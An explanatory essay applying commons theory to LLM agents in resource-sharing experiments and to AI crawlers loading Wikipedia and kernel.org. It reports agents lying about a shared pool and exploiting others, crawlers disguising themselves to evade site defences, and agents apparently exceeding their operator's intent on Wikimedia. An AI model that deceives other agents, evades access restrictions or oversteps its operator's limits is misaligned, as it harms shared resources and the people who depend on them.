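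Overuse can also leave a resource permanently depleted without destroying it. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula from biology in which a stock of size *R* grows by *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*) per round, where *K* is the largest stock the environment can support and *r* sets the speed of growth. The stock grows most when it is at half its maximum. If *K* is 100 and *r* is 0.4, a stock of 50 grows by 10, while stocks of 20 and 80 both grow by 6.4.

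People could therefore catch 6.4 units in every round whether they left 20 or 80 behind. In the model by Gupta and colleagues, the catch for a given effort is proportional to the stock, so catching 6.4 units from the smaller stock would take more than three times as much effort. Gordon was concerned with this kind of waste, although his model did not describe how fish populations grow. According to Parent and colleagues, the biologist Milner Schaefer added population growth three years later.

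### Ostrom's reply

Hardin thought that appeals to conscience would fail, because voluntary taxes would favour people without a conscience. Where private property was impractical, he recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines. In the fishery above, a 16th boat costs the others $15,000. A fee of $15,000 per boat would make a 16th boat unprofitable, so the fleet would stay at 15. A charge equal to the cost a choice imposes on others is called a *Pigouvian tax*. The fee would raise the full $225,000, but the fishermen would only break even, as they did with 30 boats, unless they got some of the money back.

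Many communities have managed shared resources without private owners or taxes. Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop objected in 1975 that economists were confusing common property, which has often worked well, with resources that anyone can use without restriction. Hardin himself later wrote of an "unmanaged commons" in Econlib's encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons*, and that phrase leaves room for commons that people do manage.

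The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources. She and her colleagues searched more than 500 case studies for those with enough information to compare. Of 44 groups of fishers, 33 had informal rules on who could fish where and how much. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. These cases were not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often communities succeed, but they show that users are not always trapped into overusing a shared resource.

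Ostrom's group also ran laboratory experiments in which eight participants divided tokens between a private investment and a shared resource. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource, and the predicted equilibrium was 64. The formula above gives the same ratio for eight users, 8/9 to 1/2. Participants who could not communicate put in even more than 64. When they could talk, they put in fewer tokens and earned more, even though nothing forced them to keep their word.

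Ostrom found that successful communities used very different specific rules, but that long-lasting arrangements tended to share some general conditions. It was clear who could use the resource and where its boundaries were. The rules suited local conditions, those who benefited more also contributed more, and most users had a say in changing the rules. People who were users themselves, or answered to them, monitored both the resource and the users. Penalties started very low and rose with repeated violations, and there was a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. Governments let users make their own rules, and large resources had several layers of organisation. In a later review of more than 100 studies, two-thirds supported the link between these conditions and success.

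Several of the conditions assume that users can be identified, and some also assume that the same users will meet again. Both assumptions hold without any effort among villagers who share a pasture, but they may both be false for AI agents.

| Condition | Must users be identifiable? | Must they meet again? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Yes | No |
| Users help to make the rules | Yes | Usually, or they have little reason to take part |
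| Monitoring the state of the resource | No | No |
| Monitoring what each user takes | Yes | No |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap settlement of disputes | Yes | Not always, but it makes people more likely to comply |

Graduated sanctions are the hardest to apply to AI agents. Villagers can recognize a neighbor who has broken the rules before, but an agent may be able to open a new account within seconds. If the first penalty is only a warning, an agent that uses a new account each time will never get more than a warning. Limits on how much each user may take have the same weakness, because one user can pose as twenty. A charge on every unit, collected in advance, avoids this problem because an agent pays the same amount however many accounts it uses.

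However, the agent itself does not have to last. It may exist for ten minutes while the company that runs it keeps using the same resource for years. If others can trace the agent to that company, they can warn it, penalise it or negotiate with it, much as villagers do with a neighbour. If they can't, the agents' principals are like the strangers Ostrom's group studied, who did not know one another and could not communicate effectively. The pessimistic predictions were largely right in those settings.

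## Language-model agents in commons experiments

Researchers have had language models play the fishermen and herdsmen in games much like those Ostrom's group ran with people. An influential early example is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues described in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). A group of agents with equal rights shared a fishery, a pasture or an environment they could pollute, for up to 12 rounds. They decided how much to take, talked to one another and reflected on what had happened, and whatever they left could regrow.

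Most groups used up the resource. According to Borah, only a small fraction of the models sustained it, and most failures occurred because the models could not reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much. Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on the question "what if everyone did this?" For example, they told agents that the lake would be empty if everyone fished more than a certain amount. Gupta and colleagues note that this improved cooperation. But the prompt also spared the agents part of the arithmetic, so they may have become better informed rather than more considerate.

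### Equal and unequal users

Some later groups did much better. In Borah's game with four users and a doubling pool, five of the six models in the main comparison sustained the pool for all 12 rounds in every run. The sixth, o4-mini, did so in two of five runs.

Borah's scoring rule may have encouraged restraint. An agent earned 1 point for every 3 units it took, plus a quarter of a point for each unit left in the pool. Taking 3 more units therefore gained it 1 point but immediately lost it 0.75, so it had little reason to take more. The four agents were also copies of one model, with nearly identical prompts and no randomness in their answers, so they would tend to take the same amount. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can pick a sustainable amount, but hardly tests whether it would exploit the restraint of others.

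Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" chose last, after seeing what the other three had taken, but had the same limit on how much it could take. A "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left. In a final version, only the king knew the size of the pool, and it could lie to the others about it. The table shows the share of runs in which the pool survived.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
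|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| **GPT-5** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **o3** | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **o4-mini** | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With only five runs per cell, 40% and 20% differ by a single run, but the overall decline is clear. When kings could lie, they did in 108 of 115 rounds, and most of them understated the pool so that the others would take less. The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to have caused the greed, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved almost identically when Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels.

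GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, but as king it took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed in the first round. An inability to work out what was sustainable therefore does not explain the kings' failures either. In the runs where the pool survived, GPT-4o and o3 kings took very little until the last round and then took a large share. A selfish but patient king would do the same, so their restraint is not good evidence of concern for the others.

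### When there is not enough for everyone

Borah's agents could take as little as they liked, but many real users have needs to meet. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model manage electricity for four households. Each household had a surplus by day and a shortage at night. After using its own battery, it could draw on a shared reserve, from which the four together needed 11 kWh every night. The reserve regrew like the fish stock in the previous section, fastest when half full.

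The researchers told each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as possible, and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate. When the reserve's maximum regrowth was at least 11 kWh per round, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept it at or very near a healthy level. But when the maximum was only 9.17 kWh, the agents practically emptied the reserve within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. The households then had to buy electricity from the grid, and at least 93% of those purchases came in the second half of the run.

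The initial shortage was small. To close it, each household would have had to cut its use by less than half a kilowatt-hour, under 5% of its nightly demand, and the agents could switch off some appliances. To check that the collapse was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated which single policy for all four households would maximise their total benefit, and found that it preserved the reserve.

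They also calculated what would happen if each household maximised only its own benefit. The result depended on how much households cared about the future. If they value each round 95% as much as the one before, electricity 12 rounds from now is worth 54% as much as electricity today, and even selfish households preserve the reserve. At 90%, it is worth only 28% as much, and selfish households drain the reserve about as badly as the language models did.

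Selfishness alone doesn't explain the collapse, because patient selfish households would have avoided it. But the models weren't necessarily impatient. The researchers point out that poor planning, a poor understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. The calculations also considered only simple policies, such as always requesting the same fraction of what a household needs.

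Each prompt described only the current state of the reserve, so the agents had no record showing that it was shrinking. Borah's agents received a summary of earlier rounds and knew how many rounds were left. This difference, together with the households' fixed needs, could explain why groups of equal agents usually preserved the pool in Borah's experiment and drained the reserve in the other.

### Reasoning and free-riding

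In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated less than ordinary language models. They used a public-goods game, where players add to a common fund instead of taking from a common pool. The result is the opposite of what we would expect if agents overused resources because they didn't think ahead.

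Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a shared fund. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. An agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so it earns more at this stage by contributing nothing. Every agent also received 20 tokens for rewarding or punishing others. If nobody spent these tokens, each agent would earn 52 tokens per round when all seven contributed everything, compared with 40 when nobody contributed.

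Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment with similar rules. The other three ordinary models gave about 14, and none of the four ever gave 5 or fewer. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4 on average, and gave 5 or fewer in 69% of its decisions. It explained one of these decisions by saying that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

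This comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. A fairer test is to vary how long the same model reasons. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, giving 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But the researchers could afford only one run at the high setting, and in that run the model gave 5 tokens or fewer in almost 30% of decisions. o1-mini did free-ride in this game, but that is weak evidence that reasoning makes models free-ride in general. All these models are at least a year and a half old.

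Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of three newer models in the energy game. With more effort, Gemini's average shortfall from the reserve's healthy level fell from 46% to 10%, but the results for GPT and Grok did not change significantly. In a fishing game by Gupta and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 survived longer than any other model when fish grew quickly, often reaching the 50-round limit.

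These results are compatible if reasoning leads agents to different conclusions in the two kinds of game. An agent that thinks carefully about a resource that regrows may conclude that restraint benefits the agent itself, whereas in a public-goods game it may conclude that contributing loses it money whatever the others do. More reasoning would then help where the problem is short-sightedness, and could hurt where individual and collective interests really conflict. This explanation fits the data, but none of these studies tested it by giving the same models both kinds of game.

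### Prompts, goals and habits

Some agents cooperate even when cooperation is pointless. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a collective-risk dilemma, a game other researchers developed to study how groups deal with climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they raise 120 in total, each player keeps their remaining units. If they fall short, they all lose everything with a known probability.

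A player who contributes an equal share of the target gives 20 and keeps 20. If nobody contributes and the risk of disaster is 10%, each player keeps 36 on average, so the target is not worth reaching. At a risk of 90%, each keeps only 4 on average, so it is well worth reaching. The break-even point is a risk of 50%. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

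Four of the five language models contributed about 20 at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although doing so benefited nobody. Changing loaded words such as "disaster" to neutral ones made little difference to this. The researchers then added a statement that only its own final cash payoff mattered to the player. The table shows average contributions per player.

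| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the goal stated, three of the four models that had wasted money at zero risk mostly stopped. But only GPT-5.6 Luna changed from contributing little at low risk to contributing its full share at high risk. The waste at zero risk is the clearer sign of a habit, because a player who was extremely afraid of losing everything might reasonably pay 20 even at a risk of 10%. When Huynh and colleagues asked the models separately which strategy paid more, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly at each level of risk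 but, like Borah's kings, did not act on the answer and contributed the same as before.

The models also differed in how much wording affected them. The original prompt hinted at an equal split. When the researchers deleted the hints, Qwen's average contribution at low and high risk rose from 18 to 35, while Gemini's stayed at 20. Grok's fell from 35 to 21 under one rewording that left the rules unchanged.

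Gupta and colleagues compared the influence of models and instructions more directly. They gave each agent either an altruistic initial norm, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible. When fish grew quickly, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival time, while the mix of altruistic and selfish agents explained only 2%. When fish grew slowly, the model explained 6%, and altruistic norms seemed to help the larger models but not the smaller ones. Altruism was sometimes harmful when fish were plentiful, because agents that caught too little starved.

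Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for players who were either selfish or concerned for the group, and then to turn those strategies into code. Across all the situations tested in a public-goods game, the group-minded strategies by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated 67–68% of the time, while those by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cooperated only 39% of the time. Two users who gave the same clear instruction to different models could therefore get quite different behaviour.

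### Punishing, voting and copying

Few experiments have tested whether talk and penalties help language models as they helped the people Ostrom studied. The GovSim agents talked to each other, but most of the newer experiments allowed no free conversation.

In the public-goods game by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could choose in every round whether to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Spending 1 token on a reward gave another member 1 token, and spending 1 token on a punishment took away 3. Punishment could have been effective, because an agent that gives nothing in a group of seven gains about 15 tokens compared with giving all 20, but would lose 18 if the other six each spent 1 token on punishing it.

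People in the earlier experiment used punishment more than rewards, at a ratio of 1.66 to 1. Every language model used rewards more than punishment, and GPT-4o's punishment-to-reward ratio was zero. Llama-3.3-70B matched people's contributions with a ratio of only 0.06, so the threat of punishment probably didn't keep its agents cooperating. They may have cooperated with so little punishment only because they were copies of a cooperative model and had no persistent free-rider to deal with.

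Punishment can also cost agents more than they gain from cooperating. The o3-mini agents at the high setting contributed an average of 12.6 tokens and would have earned about 47.5 tokens per round without punishment. They actually earned 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The agents received new identifiers every round, so a free-rider could not acquire a bad reputation.

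Voting on a rule looks more promising. In the game by Gupta and colleagues, agents could propose rules in plain language and vote on them. They could also see how well some of the others were doing and learn from them. Averaged across three models, groups survived for 16 rounds with neither feature, 18 with only learning and 27 with only voting. Voting alone sometimes worked better than both together, especially when agents started with selfish norms. One likely reason is that agents who learn from the most successful fishermen may learn to overfish. GPT-4o benefited little from voting alone, averaging 17 rounds compared with 32 for the other two models.

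Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who could copy one another. Each user chose a model and an attitude, selfish or group-minded. After playing in several groups, each user compared results with another user and was more likely to switch to the other's choice if it had earned more. The table shows how well groups did after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

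| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | 57% | 23% |
| **Common-pool resource** | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the large groups. In this public-goods game, every contribution of 1 produces 2 for the group to share. The contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so an agent gains 0.97 by giving nothing in the larger group, compared with 0.5 in the smaller one. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative agents, whose high earnings attract imitators. The exact figures depend on how strongly users respond to differences in earnings, but large groups did worse under the other settings too.

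Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population favoured a more cooperative model. With only six agents, all in the same game, copying favoured Qwen, which contributed the least. With 30 agents, it favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its share, as long as the risk was moderate or high. This is compatible with the opposite effect that Willis and colleagues found, because they enlarged the game itself, whereas Huynh and colleagues kept six players in each game. Within one game, the agent that contributes least always does best, even if it causes the group to fail, but in a larger population, agents from groups that failed can copy agents from groups that succeeded.

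### Whom the agents act for

None of these experiments gave agents real principals with something to lose. Willis and colleagues come closest. Their simulated users give a general instruction, leave the details to the model and change their minds when others do better, but they care only about their scores. The households in the energy game exist only in the prompt, and the original prompts in the public-goods and collective-risk games did not give agents a goal. An agent working for someone normally has one, so the results with a stated goal are more relevant to real delegation than those without.

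Separate principals would also bring different models to the same resource, but most of these experiments used copies of a single model. Huynh and colleagues also tested mixed groups. Six Gemini agents reached the target in all 60 comparable games, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30. Qwen typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Because the Gemini agents contributed exactly their share, one missing contribution made the whole group miss the target. Groups of Claude agents contributed slightly more than necessary, so they could still reach the target despite the shortfall. A model that always cooperates with its own copies may therefore fail to reach a shared target when someone else's agent joins the group.

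People with money at stake might also instruct their agents differently than researchers do. Huynh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who delegated the collective-risk game to artificial agents succeeded more often. To test whether this holds for language models, researchers could pay participants according to what their agents earn, let them choose the model, and allow them to rewrite their instructions after each game.

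## AI crawlers and agents on shared web infrastructure

Automated programs already use shared resources on the web on behalf of real people and companies. A public website's server can answer only so many requests at a time, and anyone can send them. AI companies send a great many, both to collect training data for their models and to look up answers for their customers.

### Who sends the requests

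Much of this traffic comes from training crawlers, programs that copy websites page by page so that developers can train models on the text and images. Search crawlers also copy pages, but they do it to build an index. A fetcher opens a page only when somebody asks a chatbot a question, while an agent might also fill in a form or buy a ticket.

So far, crawlers generate much more traffic than agents. Fastly's *AI Bots, Web Crawlers, and the Future of High-Tech* attributes 85% of the AI requests on the company's network to training crawlers and 15% to fetchers. These requests grew by 30% from January to May 2026, far faster than human traffic. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports 2025 figures from Human Security, another company that sells protection against bots. Training crawlers made up 68% of AI traffic, programs that collect data for immediate use 32%, and agents that operate websites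 1.7% (the shares add up to slightly more than 100%). Collection for immediate use had grown sevenfold in a year.

A few companies send most of the AI traffic that hosts can identify. According to Press Gazette's *Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits*, the technology company 51Degrees found that AI bots accounted for 13% of sessions on its clients' websites in May 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Two bots, one from Amazon and one from Meta, generated 63% of the sessions from the 72 AI-related bots it identified. 51Degrees sells bot protection, so it benefits if website owners worry about bots. But its figures may be too low, because bots that pass for human readers are hard to count.

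### What a page costs the host

Sending a request costs next to nothing, but the host's cost of answering it depends on the page. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, explain why. When somebody opens an article, the nearest Wikimedia data centre keeps a cached copy for the next reader in the region. If there is no recent copy, the request has to go to a core data centre, which costs much more.

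If 1,000 people in one region open the same article, only the first request has to go to the core data centre. If a crawler opens 1,000 obscure articles once each, all 1,000 requests may have to go there. Mueller and colleagues found that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. On average, a bot's page view therefore caused about 3.4 times as much of this traffic as a person's.

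Storing everything in the caches would not solve this. In the 2026 talk *Running Wikipedia on Bare Metal Open Source*, a Wikimedia engineer explained that each page exists in many versions, for example for phones and for different languages, and that edits constantly make the stored copies out of date. Caches work because people tend to read the same things. When the Catholic Church announced a new pope in 2025, Wikimedia handled a peak of 800,000 requests per second, about six times the usual rate.

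After Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled Wikimedia's normal network traffic. Some of its internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues said that this should not have caused problems, but the bandwidth used for multimedia downloads had already grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of programs collecting images for AI models, which left less room for a surge. A single download does little harm until spare capacity runs low, just as killing a bison in Hardin's example did little harm until few were left.

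Wikimedia was still citing the 50% and 65% figures in October 2026, so they don't show how the load has changed since early 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) reports that the foundation was blocking or slowing about 25% of all automated requests in March 2026, or up to billions per day.

Each page can take more processing time when a server has to assemble it from a database. In *Creepy crawlies*, Ryabitsev (2026) published measurements from git.kernel.org, a site he helps run that hosts the source code of the Linux operating system. The site receives about 6 million requests a day for pages describing individual changes to the code, and about a third get past its defences. Producing these pages for scrapers keeps 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores constantly busy, which is about two-thirds of a second of one core's time per page.

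Ryabitsev estimates, using what he says are some generous assumptions, that only about 2% of kernel.org's traffic is legitimate. Even so, the site usually responds quickly. When it goes down, the cause is usually badly designed software-testing systems that download large amounts of code from 20 machines at once, rather than scrapers. The scrapers are a permanent burden on kernel.org, but they haven't caused the kind of collapse seen in the experiments with fish and electricity.

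### When one copy would be enough

The servers and connections that deliver Wikipedia are closer to a common-pool resource than its text, which, like a weather forecast, is not one. The comparison with a fishery is still imperfect, because one copy of the text could serve any number of AI developers.

Anyone can download the whole history of Linux, about 1.48 million changes, from kernel.org in one go. The site also hosts 922 nearly identical versions of the code, each with its own page for every change, which makes about 1.4 billion pages that mostly repeat the same information. Crawlers fetch these pages one by one, which Ryabitsev calls the stupidest possible way to get the data. Serving the crawlers takes more of the site's computing power than all legitimate use, including complete downloads.

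One explanation is that operators don't want to write special software for every website. In a discussion below the article by Mueller and colleagues, Mueller suggested that they probably prefer tools that work everywhere. This saves a little programming time but imposes a cost on the host, an externality that the operator could avoid with little effort.

Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that large companies don't always have an overview of their own traffic, that several teams in a company may take the same data, and that newer companies don't understand the costs they cause. If two teams could share a copy, their company would lose nothing by requiring them to. The teams count as separate users, like agents that share a principal but are not managed jointly, although most of the harm here falls on the host.

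In other cases, operators had no good alternative. The Wikipedia editor HaeB pointed out in the same discussion that Wikimedia offered bulk copies of its text but had offered none of the images and videos in its media library, Wikimedia Commons, for more than a decade. Wikimedia's rules at the time asked automated users to download media at no more than 25 megabits per second. The collection holds 874 terabytes, according to the engineer's talk, so a crawler that obeyed this limit would need almost nine years to copy it. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape material that is already available in bulk. Bulk copies of the media would help researchers and careful operators but probably not end the scraping.

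Crawling can also pick up changes to articles that an old bulk copy misses, which helps a company whose chatbot answers questions about today's news. If every company crawls for its own copy, the host has to deliver the same new paragraph many times. Each company's motive is reasonable, but a single feed of changes that they all used would put less load on the host.

Crawler operators have less reason to hold back than fishermen do, because they can go elsewhere when a site gets crowded. Ryabitsev describes swarms of bots that sent requests to a site until it failed, moved on to another, and returned once the first had recovered.

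Hosts used to get visitors in return for letting search engines crawl them, and the crawlers slowed down when a server started returning errors. AI companies often send hardly any visitors. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026), by the owner of a 1.5-million-page database of charitable donors, reports that Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day, enough to go through the whole site in 13 days, and had never sent a visitor. For Anthropic, the owner counted about 35,000 page requests per visitor, compared with a published estimate of about 3,000 from the network company Cloudflare. One small site is not representative, but these figures show why its owner saw no benefit in letting the crawlers in.

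For Wikipedia, fewer visitors also means fewer potential editors and donors. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, human page views between March and August 2025 were 8% lower than a year earlier. AI summaries are only one possible reason, since many people now look for information on social media too.

### The cost of keeping crawlers out

Unlike Gordon's sea, every server has an owner, who is entitled to turn visitors away. Whether a website behaves like a commons therefore depends on how difficult it is to exclude visitors, as Karpoff's account of property would suggest. For a long time this was easy. A site could publish a file called robots.txt, listing the pages that automated visitors should not open, and responsible crawler operators respected it. But the file is only a request, and Petrillo and Müller say that some crawlers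 now ignore it and get around limits on download speed.

Ryabitsev describes how bots became harder to block at kernel.org. At first, they identified themselves in the line of text that every browser sends with a request, so he could block them by name. Then their operators changed that line to make them look like ordinary browsers. He started blocking internet addresses that requested implausibly many pages, and the bots came back from whole ranges of addresses. Blocking all the addresses of a large data-centre provider worked for a while, though it occasionally shut out a legitimate user.

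Then the requests started coming from millions of home and mobile connections. Each address made four or five requests and then stopped, so blocking it was useless by the time he could recognise it as a bot. At five requests per address, the 6 million requests that kernel.org now gets each day would require 1.2 million addresses. Wikimedia says the networks behind such traffic can include hundreds of millions of addresses.

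These networks are called residential proxies. Companies sell access to other people's internet connections, so that their customers' requests look as if they came from ordinary households. The owner of a connection may not know this and, as the Wikimedia engineer put it, may think they have only downloaded a solitaire game. Ryabitsev says that apps on smart televisions also share their owners' connections in this way. A household that installs such a game unintentionally makes it harder for Wikipedia to tell its readers from bots.

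Harmless motives don't explain deliberate evasion. An operator who never looked at robots.txt may have been careless, but one who disguises a crawler as a browser and pays to route its requests through strangers' home internet connections evidently expects the host to refuse, and takes the pages anyway. Deliberate evasion is still partly a collective problem, because each operator bears only a small part of the damage.

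The identity of these operators is much less clear. Ryabitsev assumes that they want training data, since people rarely look at old changes in abandoned versions of Linux, but a disguised request doesn't reveal its sender. An AI company may also buy data without knowing how the supplier collected it. The evidence of evasion is strong, but it doesn't show that the best-known AI companies are responsible.

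Agents have added another kind of unwanted traffic. Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes agents that the foundation believes OpenAI operated. They made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service of Wikidata, a database of facts. They also tried unsuccessfully to use a public note-taking tool to fetch data from other websites, and some edited the settings of a citation tool, apparently for the same purpose.

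The foundation says that this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the search service in May 2026. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which cites Wikimedia's incident report, adds that half of external queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. Even if the agents caused the outage, it would be a poor example of reasonable choices adding up to a bad result, because all the agents had one operator. If they were doing things that OpenAI did not want, the failure lay in its control over them. The foundation found no sign that the agents had used its systems to coordinate with one another.

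### How defences spread

Hosts have responded with defences that make sense for each of them but can shift the problem to others. Kernel.org put a program called Anubis in front of its pages. Before a page opens, the visitor's computer has to find a string of characters that a standard mathematical function scrambles into a result starting with four zeros. The only practical way is to try one string after another, which takes about 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average because each digit of the result can have 16 values. Requiring five zeros takes 16 times as many attempts.

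When kernel.org's puzzle required four zeros, the bots left for easier targets. They returned a few months later, so kernel.org raised the requirement to five. This made phones uncomfortably warm and their owners wait a few seconds, but it kept the bots away for another few months. Bots now solve the five-zero version too.

A challenge like this keeps a crawler out only if the page is worth less to the operator than the computing power needed to open it. Readers have to complete the same challenge, and someone with an old phone needs more time than an operator with fast servers. If operators value the pages highly, making the challenge harder may drive readers away first. Nobody receives the computing power used on the challenge, whereas a fee for fishing boats would at least bring in money for the fishermen.

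The bots moved on to easier targets, so one host's defence can harm other hosts. Suppose ten similar sites each get 1 million crawler requests a day, and one of them installs a challenge. If its crawler requests shift evenly to the other nine, each of those gets about 111,000 more a day and has a stronger reason to install a challenge too. Once all ten have one, no easier target is left, and solving the challenge becomes worthwhile for crawler operators. The sites could end up with as many crawlers as before, while their readers have to wait for the challenge to finish. What happened at kernel.org fits this pattern, although one site's records can't show why the bots came back.

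Challenges still work on some sites. PatronView's owner reports that visitors solve only 0.24% of its CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, and says the bots don't try to solve them. A puzzle and a calculation are different obstacles, so this doesn't show that CAPTCHAs would protect kernel.org. The bots' operators may also be willing to spend more to get the history of Linux than a list of donors.

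Another defence is to offer fewer features. Kernel.org is switching some off to leave fewer pages to crawl, and Ryabitsev has told users to expect to lose some functions, at least if they don't log in. Someone who wants to compare two old versions of a program may then need an account, or have to download all the code, because crawlers were using the comparison function millions of times.

Wikimedia has instead made its rate limits depend on identification. About a third of requests to its APIs came from unidentified senders when *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) announced the change. Anonymous programs now get low limits, while programs that identify themselves or log in get higher ones. Bots approved by Wikipedia's volunteers are exempt. This favours people who maintain the encyclopedia over those who only take from it, much as the successful communities Ostrom studied distinguished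 members from outsiders.

Wikimedia had previously advised programs not to log in, because caches work better for anonymous requests. Tweed did not expect the change to increase the load much, but it shows that defences can have drawbacks even when they don't exclude anyone. Defences can also affect privacy. Wikimedia says it tries to recognise human visitors without tracking them extensively, which is harder than recognising them by tracking everyone, as a company might.

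Some defences don't make a site worse for people. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Better detecting bots and replacing our CAPTCHA* (2026) describes a trial of hCaptcha, an outside service that shows a puzzle only when a visitor's behaviour looks suspicious. Wikimedia used to test everyone, but it estimates that only about 2% of human users now see a puzzle. New accounts rose by about 10%, while the rate at which reviewers blocked accounts fell by 31%. But the trial covered only account creation and some kinds of editing. Protecting ordinary reading is a different problem, because a crawler doesn't need an account and leaves no edits for volunteers to inspect.

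### Archives shut out with the scrapers

The Internet Archive is a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine has preserved more than a trillion web pages since 1996. According to Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026), more than 340 local news sites in the United States now restrict its access to their articles. Their publishers worry that AI companies could take the articles from the archive, but no publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that this has happened.

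This dispute is mainly about content, not server capacity. SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine* quotes a spokesperson for The New York Times, who said the newspaper blocks the archive's bot because the Wayback Machine gives everyone, including AI companies, unauthorised access to Times articles. That is a reasonable concern for a newspaper that sells subscriptions. Blocking AI crawlers on its own site would do little if they could get the same articles free from the archive.

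But the archive's value to journalists depends on many publishers taking part. *A Thank You to Journalists Supporting the Wayback Machine* (Graham, 2026), by the Wayback Machine's director, cites a Pew Research Center study that found 38% of web pages from a decade earlier were no longer accessible. The archive's own analysis found that the Wayback Machine had saved about 15% of the pages that would otherwise have been lost. In a petition covered by Nieman Lab, one reporter said he needs old articles from local papers that have since closed. When a newspaper blocks the archive, it protects its own articles, but much of the loss falls on reporters elsewhere and on future historians.

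SAN reports that USA Today Co. owns 80% of these sites, so there were fewer independent choices than sites. A publisher with hundreds of newspapers bears more of the loss itself, since its own reporters may need the old articles, and it could reverse hundreds of blocks with one decision. A few agreements between the archive and large publishers might therefore restore most of the access. Graham says that the archive already limits bulk downloading and is working with publishers.

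The archive is also easier to exclude than the scrapers that publishers are worried about. Its crawlers use names that Nieman Lab could look up in the sites' robots.txt files, but listing a name doesn't stop a scraper that hides behind home internet connections. Stricter rules can therefore reduce honest crawling much more than disguised crawling, and may even give some operators a reason to disguise their crawlers.

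### Proving who is asking

An identification standard could help a host treat an archive differently from a scraper. Petrillo and Müller point out that anyone can claim to be a particular bot, so the name a program sends with its requests is not enough to identify it. The engineer's talk mentions crawlers that pretend to be Google's. An operator could identify its program more safely by signing each request with a secret key, which an impostor wouldn't have, and the host could check the signature against the matching public key.

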